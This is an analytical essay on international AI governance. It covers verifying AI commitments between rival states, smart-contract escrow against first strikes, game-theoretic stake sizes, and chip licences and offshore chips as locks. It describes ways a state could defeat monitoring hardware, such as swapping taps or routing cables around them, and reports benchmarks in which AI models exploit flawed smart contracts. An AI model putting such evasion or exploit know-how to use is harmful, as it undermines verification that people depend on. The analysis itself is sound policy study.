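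Comparing an item with a reference is even easier for AI models than for warheads, because identical files have the same hash. But the reference has to be genuine. A warhead on a missile in service probably is, since its owner depends on it for defense, but the AI model that A offers for inspection may not be the one A depends on.

The largest difference is that a model can be copied, so a country that deletes one may still have it, whereas dismantling a warhead leaves the country with one fewer. Neither check can find what a country hasn't declared. A few dozen hidden warheads might not change much between countries that each have thousands, but a single hidden model could change a great deal if it were far enough ahead. The model would still need chips to run on, so ruling out hidden models depends heavily on finding the chips.

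Warhead inspectors also had an easier measurement to make. They could avoid electronics because a tube of gel can do the comparison. Checking an AI job means repeating it, which takes billions of calculations, so simple glass parts can control where the data goes but can't do the checking.

### How close any of this is to use

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that training would work well across many small data centers, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that treaties would cover even secret military uses. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort, with special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center for confidential checks. Rules about AI in weapons would remain hard to verify even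 then.

A single shared data center like this would be easier to guard than dozens of Cankaya's sealed rooms. But A would have to send its secrets there, whereas the sealed rooms keep A's data inside A's own buildings.

Baker and colleagues expected that a state could get around the technical checks until research made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development, but that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology.

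Some of that development has begun. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version of their tap in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, far below the 100 billion that a typical data center link carries, but other researchers have built some of the components to run at full speed. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These tests cover a few racks, and the think tank IFP has recommended that a consortium of government and industry coordinate building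 a fully verifiable data center.

Even a finished system would depend on the people who built and installed it. A would have to be sure that B's tap contained no hidden transmitter, and B would have to be sure that A had not replaced the tap with a replica or run a cable around it. Copying every output to both sides and opening randomly chosen devices would reduce these risks. But Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make equipment that a capable state can't secretly alter, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment at all times. The guards might need to come from several countries so that they could also watch one another.

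## How would a smart contract punish a first strike?

If A is ahead, or soon will be, no honest proof can reassure B. B needs another reason to believe that A won't attack, and a smart contract could provide one by confiscating the large deposit of whichever side struck first. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, and they have held and moved money for about a decade.

### What the computers agree on

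A bank keeps one record of who owns what, and its customers have to trust it. A blockchain replaces the bank with many computers that each keep a copy of the record. To pay B, A writes a message, signs it with a private key (a long secret number that controls A's account), and sends the signed message to the network. The computers check the signature and A's balance, then add the payment to a batch called a block. Each block includes a hash of the previous block, so changing an old payment would change every later hash, and the other computers would reject the altered copy.

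The computers also have to agree on which block comes next, or A could spend the same money twice by sending different messages to different computers. On Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, operators called validators put up deposits and vote on new blocks. A block is final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Validators with at least a third of the deposits would have to cast conflicting votes to finalize a conflicting block, and the network would confiscate deposits from those who did. Bitcoin relies on computing power instead, and anyone with more than half of it could rewrite recent payments.

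This agreement covers only the order of the messages and the resulting balances. The computers can agree that A sent B $10 at noon, but not that A launched a missile.

A smart contract is a program with its own account on the ledger. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) compares it to a ticket machine, which takes in money and gives out tickets by fixed rules, and can return only money already inside it. Every validator runs the program and should get the same result, so a party that owes money can't stop the payment by refusing to pay.

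### From deposit to forfeit

A common form is the multi-signature escrow, which releases money when, for example, two of three key holders sign. If A and B disagree, an arbitrator with the third key decides. A contract against first strikes could build on this and work as follows:

1. **Deposit.** A and B agree on what counts as a strike, how long the promise lasts and who will arbitrate. Each then sends the contract, say, $4 billion in cryptocurrency. If one side has not paid by the deadline, the contract refunds the other.
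2. **Monitoring.** For the next two years the contract does nothing. Governments and the arbitrator watch for an attack by their usual means.
3. **Accusation.** B signs a message accusing A. The contract freezes both stakes, so that A can't collect its money when the two years end. B might also have to add a smaller deposit, which it loses if the accusation turns out to be false.
4. **Ruling.** The arbitrator investigates and signs a ruling.
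5. **Forfeit or return.** If the arbitrator finds that A struck first, the contract takes A's stake and returns B's. If nobody makes an accusation, or the arbitrator rejects it, both sides get their money back at the end.

An attacker that won the war could exploit several of these rules. If the contract keeps the two-of-three rule, for example, A could capture B's key, or force B's surviving leaders to sign, and then take back everything. The contract should therefore not release money early, even when both sides ask for it.

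Paying the forfeited stake to the victim, as in Lehmann's version, has a similar weakness, because A might control B's accounts by then. It also gives B a reason to falsely report an attack. Destroying the money would avoid both problems, though B would get no compensation.

A strike might also kill the arbitrator or cut its communications. If the contract returned the stakes whenever no ruling arrived, A would have a reason to silence the arbitrator. If it destroyed the stakes instead, a long network failure could cost each side $4 billion. Freezing the stakes for several years and naming replacements for the arbitrator looks safer than either. But a party with a decisive advantage could threaten the replacements too, so the arbitrator would need to rule before A had won.

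### The case for binding states this way

Reinsberg (2020) argues in *Fully-automated liberalism* that smart contracts could partly make up for the lack of a court above states. A dominant state can uphold a set of rules, but it tends to write them to suit itself, and nobody can stop it from breaking them. International organizations mostly have to rely on persuasion and incentives. A smart contract that already holds a state's deposit can seize it without that state's cooperation if the state breaks the rules.

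The contract would also bind future governments. Reinsberg gives the example of the Paris climate agreement, which President Obama joined and President Trump left. If Obama had staked money on American participation, the contract would have sent that money to a fund for poorer countries when Trump withdrew. A contract can also take effect only once enough other states comply, which protects the first to join from being exploited. A government might also trust a program with a deposit that it would never give to a foreign bank.

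Reinsberg imagines a climate policy system in which states that miss their emissions targets lose their deposits to people who plant trees. Lehmann notes that Rangeley and Mignano extended the idea to non-aggression treaties in 2024. Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, go much further and expect governance to become the most important use of blockchains, though they include a chapter on its limits.

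Reinsberg also sees serious obstacles. A contract can judge a condition automatically and unambiguously only if the relevant events happen on the blockchain itself. It also has to provide for every contingency in advance, while diplomats often leave treaties vague on purpose so they can adapt them later. The most powerful states have the most to lose from guaranteed punishment, so they may stay out or promise very little. A climate agreement could still do some good without one large country, but a first-strike contract is useless unless the two most dangerous rivals both sign it.

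### Lehmann's two nations

Lehmann tests the idea on two imaginary nations that have long been close to war, each afraid that the other would gain by striking first. If Nation A says that Nation B has attacked and B denies it, the contract can't determine who is right. Neither side can be the judge, so they need a third party that both trust. Lehmann argues that most of the promised automatic enforcement disappears once a person has to make the ruling. The contract is then an escrow account on a blockchain, with several problems that ordinary escrow accounts do not have.

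The contract can't take money from a country's reserves, so both nations have to deposit the full stake in advance. The stake has to be in cryptocurrency, which they could mine or buy. In 2024 the Bitcoin network created new coins worth about $30 million a day, so a state that supplied a tenth of the network's computing power would have needed roughly three and a half years to earn $4 billion. Buying the coins is more realistic, since Tesla once bought $1.5 billion worth in a single quarter. The stake deters an attack only if its owner expects to be able to sell the coins afterwards.

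Cryptocurrency prices also swing widely. If the price halves, so does the penalty, and this could happen just as a crisis begins and the penalty matters most. The nations could deposit more than they need, but that makes the contract more expensive. (How large the stake would have to be is a separate and harder question.)

The two nations could instead use a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. But the issuer is normally a company, which governments can pressure, and it can freeze tokens. White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, describes a thief who immediately swapped stolen tokens for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and disguised the trail, which put the funds beyond the issuers' reach. The nations would have to choose between a stake whose value may collapse and one that a company could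 freeze.

Private keys are another weakness. Nobody can reset a lost key, so an arbitrator that loses its key can't report a violation. A hacker who steals the key can award the money to either side. Lehmann assumes that each account depends on a single key. Designers can reduce the danger, but not eliminate it, by requiring several. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, divided its signing key among 150 validators, required 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days. White reports that a thief still took $12 million with a transaction that carried the service's own signature.

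The arbitrator in a first-strike contract could be hacked just as crypto companies have been, and its attackers would be far more capable. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports that wallet breaches made up more than three-quarters of the $268 million in losses in November 2026, by the security firm CertiK's count. The largest theft so far, of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October, apparently began with one engineer's laptop. According to Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, the intruders got into the company's systems and approved the withdrawals themselves. Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026) notes that they did not need to steal a key.

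Lehmann's remaining objections are about publicity and reputation. On a public blockchain, anyone can read the terms, the account details and the amounts. This may build trust between the nations, but it also helps attackers. Governments may not want to be associated with a technology known for crime and price swings, or to encourage money that their central banks do not control. A private ledger run by approved operators, which Reinsberg describes as an option, would avoid some of these problems, but the fewer the operators, the easier it is for a state to bribe or threaten enough of them.

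### What ordinary escrow has done

States have used escrow without blockchains. In 1981 Iran deposited the equivalent of $3.95 billion in 2024 money under the Algiers Accords, which ended the hostage crisis with the United States. In 2003 Libya deposited the equivalent of $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank to end sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Lehmann considers these deposits the best historical comparison for a smart treaty. They show that hostile governments will sometimes put billions under someone else's control.

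However, both deposits settled claims about past events, and neither was a penalty for starting a future war. In both cases, the depositor was also much weaker than the United States. Lehmann leaves open why states have not used escrow more often. If they avoid it because they dislike giving up money or accepting a judge, they will have the same objections to escrow on a blockchain.

Lehmann does grant that smart treaties have one real advantage: they put the money outside any nation's jurisdiction. This could matter a great deal to the United States and China, because a contract on a large blockchain has no head office for either of them to threaten. Almost any bank able to hold billions of dollars for them would be in a country that one of them could pressure, and most banks depend on access to the dollar.

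The advantage is smaller than it looks, because people and companies still operate the surrounding system. According to *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists* (Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues, 2026), Binance and its partners set out to freeze the stolen assets and had located about $3 billion of them by the day the exchange announced the loss. A government could similarly order exchanges not to buy coins that a rival had withdrawn from a contract. The rival would then have its stake back but might be unable to spend it.

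### Who would decide that a strike had happened?

A and B could appoint one arbitrator, such as a neutral government or an international court. It could weigh evidence and deal with unforeseen events. But A would need to bribe, threaten or hack only one organization.

A panel is harder to corrupt, but a voting rule that makes false convictions harder also makes true findings easier to block. Suppose nine countries sit on the panel and six must agree that a strike occurred. B would have to win over six of them to convict A falsely, while A could block a true finding by winning over four. If the threshold were eight, B would need eight members and A would need only two. The number needed to convict and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the size of the panel. Members that trade heavily with A might side with it even without a bribe.

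Some blockchain services let holders of a special token vote on what happened. On Augur, which Reinsberg discusses, voters earn fees and have a reason to be honest, because their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the results. But the less the tokens are worth, the weaker that reason is. If all the tokens were worth $500 million, A could buy most of them and decide the vote for much less than the $4 billion it would lose from an honest verdict.

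Reinsberg also suggests prediction markets. Traders might buy a ticket that pays $1 if A attacks B by June, and a price of 90 cents would suggest they think an attack is very likely. Lehmann objects that someone still has to decide whether the tickets pay out. A "self-resolving" market avoids this by treating the final price as the truth, but then the price is no longer tied to anything outside the market. Anyone with billions at stake could afford to push the price up or down.

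Sensors could report some attacks directly. Seismometers and radiation detectors can pick up a nuclear explosion, and satellites can see missile launches. However, detecting an explosion does not show who caused it, and a faulty or hacked sensor could trigger the penalty by mistake. Reinsberg notes that someone could fool a solar sensor with an ultraviolet lamp. Lehmann points out that whoever runs the sensors also becomes the trusted third party. Sensor data would be more useful as evidence for a panel than as a direct trigger.

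All these methods work poorly for a covert cyberattack. Suppose B's missile command network fails, and B finds malicious software that resembles A's earlier tools. The best evidence is on B's own computers, where B could have planted it. B may have better evidence from spying on A but be unwilling to show it to a panel. A third country could also have copied A's tools to start a fight. If the software had been installed but had not yet done anything, the panel would have to decide whether A was spying or preparing to strike.

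In the Binance case, the analysis company TRM Labs blamed a North Korean group with "high confidence" on the day the exchange announced the theft, according to Matthews. It relied partly on private intelligence and partly on the public blockchain, where investigators could follow the money. An attack on a military network would leave no such public trail. Someone could frame A if the panel accepted "high confidence", but if the panel demanded near certainty, A could probably attack covertly and keep its stake.

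A panel that uses sensor data as evidence therefore looks like the best way to judge open attacks, but no available method would reliably judge deniable ones.

### Punishing a missing proof

The contract could instead punish something that happens on the blockchain. It can check a zero-knowledge proof, because the proof is a file and checking it is a calculation. Contracts on Ethereum already check such proofs for large batches of payments. Nobody has built a version for rival AI powers, but the parts could be combined fairly easily.

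Suppose A and B must each prove every month that a committed AI system scores below an agreed ceiling. After each side has committed to its system, the contract publishes a fresh random number that selects the test questions, so neither can reuse an old proof. Each then has a week to send a new one. Missing the deadline costs 5% of the $4 billion stake, or $200 million. A second miss in a row costs another 20% of the original stake, and a third costs the rest. These penalties apply whatever the reason for the miss, and neither side has to make an accusation to trigger them.

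The rivals could also run their private comparison of scores through the contract. Each would post its messages to the ledger by a deadline, so everyone could see who had stopped. This would address the problem of a party quitting once it learns the answer. In 2014 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the principle with a Bitcoin lottery in which a player who quit early lost a deposit.

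In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest a related agreement, in which AI systems that develop other AI or run AI companies would commit not to build anything above a certain level of ability without enough safeguards, so long as others did the same. Chan and colleagues consider smart contracts promising for such agreements, but warn that they only work where a reliable digital source reports the facts. A proof could supply the score of a declared system, but not of a hidden one.

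A full test might need thousands of proof files as large as FlashProve's, and storing them on a public blockchain would be extremely expensive. A could instead send one short proof that it had checked all the long ones, but short proofs are easier for a mathematically advanced rival to forge. A ledger run by several governments could store the long proofs, but A and B would then have to trust those governments to accept their messages on time.

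The main benefit of the contract is that a government would start losing money within a week of withholding a proof. Under an ordinary treaty, it can delay an inspection for months while its diplomats argue about the terms. A missing proof would also warn B that something was wrong, which might be worth more to B than the penalty.

The contract would not punish the strike itself. A could send a valid proof on Monday, attack on Tuesday and send another valid proof a month later. As long as A's declared system stayed below the ceiling, the contract would return A's whole stake.

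A smart contract might even punish the victim of a first strike. If B destroyed A's data centers, A could no longer produce proofs and would lose its stake, while B continued to meet every deadline. If the forfeited money went to B, the contract would pay B for attacking.

One remedy would be to destroy both stakes whenever either side stayed silent for too long. B would then lose its own money by disabling A's computers. But A could also destroy B's stake at any time by sacrificing its own, and a long accidental failure would destroy both stakes. It may be better to split the money. The contract would control a small part, depending on the proofs, and a panel would control a larger part, depending on who attacked whom. The same approach could in principle apply to physical assets such as chips, if a device could enforce the contract's decision.

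### When the contract itself has a flaw

In June 2016 a thief took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on Ethereum. When an investor withdrew money, the fund's code sent the payment before updating its records. The thief used a program that repeatedly requested another payment before the update. The code ran as written, but its programmers had not intended to allow these withdrawals.

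Most of the Ethereum community then adopted a new version of the ledger that undid the theft, while a minority kept using the old version, where the thief still had the money. Reinsberg points out that nobody had agreed in advance how to handle such an attack, so people had to improvise.

*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) classifies smart contracts as strong or weak according to how hard they are to revoke or change. The DAO's contracts had seemed strong, but a determined majority overrode the result. A majority could also reverse a country's forfeiture of billions, or the network could split into one version where the country had lost its stake and another where it had not. Nations A and B would have to trust that the network's operators would not take sides in a war.

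AI has made flaws in contracts much easier to find. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed in the previous five years. In a simulation, the models together robbed 207 of them. Two of the models also searched 2,849 live contracts with no known flaws, and each found two flaws. Searching with one of the models cost an average of $1.22 per contract. A real thief independently exploited one of the flaws four days after it was discovered.

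Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, using 12 flaws discovered after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all of them, taking $35 million in the simulation. The sum Anthropic's newest model could take had doubled about every three weeks since late 2025. A few large contracts account for much of this total, so it is a rough measure of skill. The tests also used contracts known to be vulnerable, so they do not show that AI could steal from a carefully written one.

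A first-strike contract could be short and simple, and mathematicians could prove that its code followed a precise description of the rules. Both sides could also search it for flaws with their best AI before depositing anything, but a side that found a flaw might keep it secret to use later. The contract would have to stay secure for years while attackers' tools improved. The elliptic-curve weakness that AI reportedly found in 2026 could also matter, because Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures rely on elliptic curves.

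AI can also help with repairs. EVMBench, a set of 120 flaws from real contract code, measures how well AI agents find, fix and exploit them. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), EVMBench's creators concluded that agents had more trouble finding flaws than fixing or exploiting them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers the same three tasks using 541 real incidents, but it tests repairs only on contracts designed to be upgradeable.

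If nobody can change the contract, its flaws can't be repaired, but a single trusted party with the power to change it could also steal the stakes or cancel the penalty. Requiring both A and B to sign any repair would prevent this in peacetime, but after an attack, a side that benefited from a flaw would refuse to sign.

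## How much must be at stake for the promise to be believed?

A stake prevents a first strike only if losing it would hurt the attacker more than the strike would help. A small game with invented numbers shows how to calculate the stake needed.

### Greed and fear

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to strike or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good or bad each outcome is for each side, with peace at 0.

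| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −100, B 30 |
| A strikes | A 30, B −100 | A −60, B −60 |

If B holds back, A gets 30 by striking and 0 by holding back. If B strikes, A loses 60 by striking too and 100 by holding back. So A does better by striking whatever B does, which in game theory means that striking dominates. B is in the same position. Both therefore strike and each loses 60, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

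A has two motives for not holding back. One is greed, because A could gain 30 if B stays peaceful. The other is fear, because A would avoid the loss of 40 that comes from being the only one to hold back.

Suppose that each side deposits a stake and that the contract destroys the stake of any side that strikes. A stake of 30 cancels the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, so it removes greed as a motive for striking. Removing fear as a motive takes a stake of 40, because A would then lose 100 whether or not it struck back. A stake even slightly above 40 makes holding back the better choice in every case.

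If the stake is between 30 and 40, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. With a stake of 35, A does best by matching B's choice to attack or hold back, so it will attack if it thinks B is more likely than not to attack. With a stake of 39, A would attack only if it were more than 90% sure that B would. With a stake of 31, A would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of B attacking, so a false rumor could start a war that neither side wanted.

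The contract could instead give a lone attacker's stake to the victim, and destroy both stakes if both sides struck. A stake of 30 would then be enough to counter both motives. If B struck, A would lose 90 by striking too, but only 70, after compensation, by holding back. A stake of 20 would be enough to counter fear alone.

But a victim that had been destroyed or conquered could not collect the money. B would know this beforehand, so the promise of compensation would not reduce its fear, and the stake would have to be 40 again. Compensation is more useful against limited attacks, such as the destruction of one data center.

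Rivals could also reduce the temptation by sharing each other's gains and losses. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) show how to calculate the largest share of its own gains and losses that each player can keep while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. In this game, that share is about 69%, so each side would have to take on about 31% of the other's result. Companies could come close to this by owning stock in each other. Countries can't share the deaths in a nuclear war, and any sharing agreement would still need something to enforce it.

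### Hostages

Rulers gave hostages as stakes long before blockchains existed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) recommended studying hostages as a way to make agreements work without trust or courts. He imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, which would make an American nuclear attack on Russia almost unthinkable. But this would work only if the Russians believed that American leaders cared about the children. Similarly, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't dislike her.

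Schelling also pointed out that a penalty works only if it is large enough to change the choice of the person making the promise. If it is too small, that person will break the promise anyway and incur the penalty as well.

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives an example from twelfth-century England of a hostage failing to secure a promise. John Marshal made King Stephen a promise and handed over his son William as a guarantee, so Stephen took his army elsewhere. John used the time to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to do it. An automatic contract would carry out the threat, but it would not correct Stephen's other mistake, overestimating how much John valued the stake.

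The formal theory also sets an upper limit on the stake. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) reviews models in which a stake works if it is worth more to its owner than the gain from cheating. If the owner can also lose it through bad luck, a very large stake will put off honest parties. If the contract punishes an innocent side 10% of the time, that side expects to lose 4 with a stake of 40, but 60 with a stake of 600, which is as bad as the war the contract was meant to prevent.

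### When one side is heading for dominance

The two sides in the game were equals, but the situation is more dangerous when A is about to gain a decisive advantage. Schelling wrote that a nation close to an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon may want to renounce it, "if there is any possible way to do so", before a desperate enemy attacks.

Patell and Guest adapted standard models of signaling between states to this case. Their model has three steps:

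1. A is either restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating B, or aggressive. A knows which, but B knows only the odds. A chooses how large a cost to take on in order to reassure B.
2. B sees what A has done and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would end the game and hurt both sides.
3. If B waits, A obtains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If A does not, both sides get 0.

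Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive A would gain 50 from dominating B, and B would lose 100 from being dominated. Without reassurance, B will wait only if it thinks there is at most a 20% chance that A is aggressive, because a 20% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 20.

A might try to show good intentions by paying a cost that it can't recover whatever it does later, such as giving away a large sum of money. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, since success would bring it 50 and avoid a war that costs it 20. A restrained A would pay at most 20, because it gains only by avoiding war. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore deter a restrained A first, so B can learn nothing from the payment. Spreading the cost over many years makes no difference if A has to pay it regardless of its conduct.

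A stake is different because A loses it only by breaking its promise. If dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive A, it would still gain 10 by using its advantage with 40 at stake, but nothing with 50 at stake. The stake therefore has to be at least equal to the gain from dominance. Both kinds of state would be willing to put up such a stake, so B still would not know which kind it faced, but it would no longer need to know, because even an aggressive A would gain nothing by breaking its promise.

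The required stake rises if A worries that B will catch up. If an aggressive A expects to lose 10 by leaving its advantage unused, the stake must be 60. If it expects to lose more than 20, it would rather fight at once than accept a stake above 70. This is the only case in which Patell and Guest find that a stake can separate aggressive states from restrained ones, because only a restrained state would agree to it. B would learn that A is aggressive when A refused the stake, but the result would be a war.

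A country can also stake its reputation, which needs no escrow account, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a cheat by treating it worse in future, but a dominant state would have little need of them. It would still lose the advantages of being admired rather than feared, which Patell and Guest consider a real but probably insufficient deterrent.

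### Changes in power and in intentions

A stake that looks large to A today may look small to it later. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The United States produces about $30 trillion worth of goods and services a year, so a stake of $4 billion equals roughly 70 minutes of output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same stake would equal seven minutes. The stake has to be large enough that A will still value it more than the gain from dominance when dominance is within reach.

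A's intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. New leaders may take office, or the current ones may become more ambitious as their power grows. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today, but thinks that with probability p it will have become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, and that an aggressive A would give up the stake to gain dominance. B loses 100p on average if it waits and 20 if it fights, so it will wait only if p is at most 20%, the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from being dominated.

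If B would lose 1,000 by being dominated, the limit falls to 2%. Even a 20% limit is not very generous. If A had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the chance of it doing so within five years would be about 23%.

A stake that outweighed even the most ambitious successor's gain would solve this problem, but it might be impossibly large. A could also try to make p smaller, for example by requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, as Patell and Guest suggest. This requirement would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a first strike by AI-controlled weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and be over within a week.

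### When the penalty might fail

In Patell and Guest's model, A always loses its stake if it uses its advantage. In practice, the arbitrator might fail to identify the attacker, or A might take the stake back by force. If A loses the stake only with probability q, its expected loss is q times the stake, so the stake must be at least the gain divided by q. For a gain of 50, the stake must be at least 100 if the penalty works half the time and at least 500 if it works one time in ten.

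Mistaken penalties raise the required stake further, because A might lose its stake even if it keeps its promise. If the contract punishes 50% of attackers and 10% of innocent parties, attacking raises A's chance of losing the stake by only 40 percentage points, so the stake must be 125. No stake would be large enough if innocent parties were as likely to lose it as guilty ones.

### Return, growth and theft

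Patell and Guest see three main difficulties with holding the stake in escrow. One is deciding when to return it. If A gets its money back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day. B can foresee this, so a stake returned while A is still dominant may do little to dissuade B from a preventive war.

Keeping the money forever doesn't work either, because threatening to confiscate money that A will never get back doesn't deter it. Returning the money in the distant future also weakens the threat. If A values $100 now the same as $105 a year from now, $100 billion due in 20 years is worth about $38 billion to it today. The stake would have to be about 2.7 times as large to make up for this, unless it earned interest for A in the meantime.

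Patell and Guest prefer a stake that A can keep using but someone else can take away, such as AI chips in another country. Alternatively, A could get its stake back several years after its AI reached an agreed level. B could use those years to negotiate or to develop its own AI. A temporary stake would be enough if A's advantage were also temporary, since the promise would not have to outlast the advantage.

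A government would also struggle to persuade its citizens to hand over a stake large enough to matter, and economic growth would then shrink the stake relative to output. A stake worth 10% of A's annual output would be worth only 1.25% of it after A's economy had doubled three times.

Patell and Guest suggest staking things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. It is hard to believe that leaders prepared to attack a nuclear power would hold back to avoid losing the original Declaration of Independence. Their other idea, a stake that grows with the economy, is more promising. But A would have to keep adding to the stake as its advantage grew, and could stop paying. B would take the missed payment as a warning, but it might come too late for B to do anything about it.

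The last difficulty is that a country able to overpower B may also be able to overpower whoever holds the stake, and steal it. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the stake as soon as it noticed the attack. A would then have to surprise B and the holder at the same time, which is harder than surprising B alone. If a smart contract held the stake, A's soldiers would have no vault to enter, but the contract's arbitrator would be as exposed to attack as any other holder.

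### Strongest where it is least needed

These difficulties get worse as A pulls further ahead. The gain from dominance rises, and the chance of successfully punishing A falls. Near parity, a strike might gain A 10, and the penalty might work 90% of the time, so a stake of about 11 would be enough. With a decisive advantage, the gain might be 500 and the penalty might work 10% of the time, which would require a stake of 5,000. The required stake grows by a factor of about 450, although the gain grows only by a factor of 50.

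Near parity, however, A already has a good reason not to strike, because B can strike back. Schelling compared the nuclear balance to an exchange of hostages, in which each country leaves its population at the other's mercy. The comparison holds only while neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. If A gained a decisive advantage, its own population would be safe while B's remained in danger. A financial stake would then have to replace the fear of nuclear retaliation, just when A was best able to escape the penalty.

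The stake could still matter in cases between these extremes. Suppose A would gain 50 if its strike disarmed B, but would lose 100 if B retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is 50%, A expects to lose 25 by striking, and no stake is necessary. If the chance is 30%, A expects to gain 5, so a reliable stake of just over 5 would deter it. If the chance is only 5%, A expects to gain 42.5, and a country that strong might well get its stake back.

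### Rivals who are not sure

Much of this pessimism assumes that B is certain of the worst. Patell and Guest's more hopeful case, in which B is unsure and partial reassurance may be enough, can also be quantified.

Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A will get one if so, and a 60% chance that A will then use it. B's risk of being dominated is about 25%. With the earlier costs of 20 for war and 100 for being dominated, B attacks when this risk is above 20%, so it attacks. Now suppose A puts up a stake that would deter a quarter of the governments that might otherwise use the advantage. The chance that A would use it falls from 60% to 45%, and B's overall risk falls to about 19%. B waits, even though the stake would not deter the other three-quarters of those governments.

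A stake much smaller than the value of dominance could therefore prevent a war, but only if B was already close to its limit. The limit also depends on how B would attack. If B could stop A's progress through sabotage that cost it only 2, it would act whenever the risk was above 2%, and the same stake would not change its decision.

Patell and Guest consider only A's stake, but under a two-sided contract B would have one too. A preventive war would count as a first strike, so B would lose its stake by starting one. If that stake was 10 and the penalty was certain, B would lose 30 from a war instead of 20. Its limit would rise from 20% to 30%, so it would wait at a risk of 25% even if A's stake had not reassured it at all. B's penalty would be easier to enforce than A's, because B is the weaker side and less able to take its stake back by force. But B might refuse to sign, because the contract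 would increase its losses from a war during the only period when it could still stop A.

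## Can chips, weapons and AI systems themselves be locked to the promise?

A smart contract can easily hold money, but money may be the wrong stake. It matters less to A as AI makes A richer, and A can start a war without the money it staked. A's AI chips, weapons and models matter more, since A would need them to carry out an attack or benefit from one.

Chips, weapons and AI systems are also much harder for a rule to control. Code on a blockchain can't switch off a data center, so either another country has to hold the chips or the chips have to contain a lock. A weapon would need a lock that controls when it can fire. AI models are easy to copy, so a rule can control them only through their training or the chips that run them. Researchers have proposed several such controls, and engineers have built some of the parts, but no state has used them to make a binding AI commitment to a rival.

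### Chips kept in another country

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. For any leading state A, the arrangement would work like this:

1. A installs the chips in country C and keeps using them remotely to train and run its models.
2. C watches for a first strike by A, or relies on an agreed panel to report one.
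3. If A strikes, C seizes or destroys the chips.

A never needs the chips back, so nobody has to decide when to return the stake. The loss A risks also grows as AI becomes more valuable, at least while chips stay scarce.

The arrangement depends on C, which A might bribe, threaten or invade. C could also seize the chips when A had done nothing wrong and become an AI power itself. Even if C is honest, it may act too late. If A has already used the chips to design its weapons and plan its attack, losing the chips will hurt A's economy but won't protect B.

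Chips also go out of date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A could therefore escape the agreement within about four years, without breaking any rule, by installing all its new chips at home. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require A to send a fixed share of its new chips to C, and B could treat a missed delivery as a warning.

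### Disabling the attacker's own assets

Automatic degradation punishes a first strike without needing country C. A and B agree which of A's assets are at risk, what evidence would count as a first strike, and how long the punishment lasts. They then fit each asset with a device that locks or destroys it if that evidence arrives. Patell and Guest's example is a switch that cuts the power to A's military data centers. They add that a crude version without the automatic trigger may already exist, because hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group the US government links to China, have broken into American infrastructure.

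The device would be on A's territory, where A's engineers could cut its cable the night before an attack. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block any "stop" signal. They conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a signed license that expires. After a strike, nobody would renew the license, and the chip would stop working when it ran out.

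The right length for a license is hard to choose. If A renews a 90-day license the day before it attacks, its chips will run for 89 days after the attack begins, which may be longer than the war. With a one-day license, the chips would stop almost at once, but anyone whose signature is required, possibly B, could then shut down A's data centers on any day by not signing.

### Weapons that can only answer an attack

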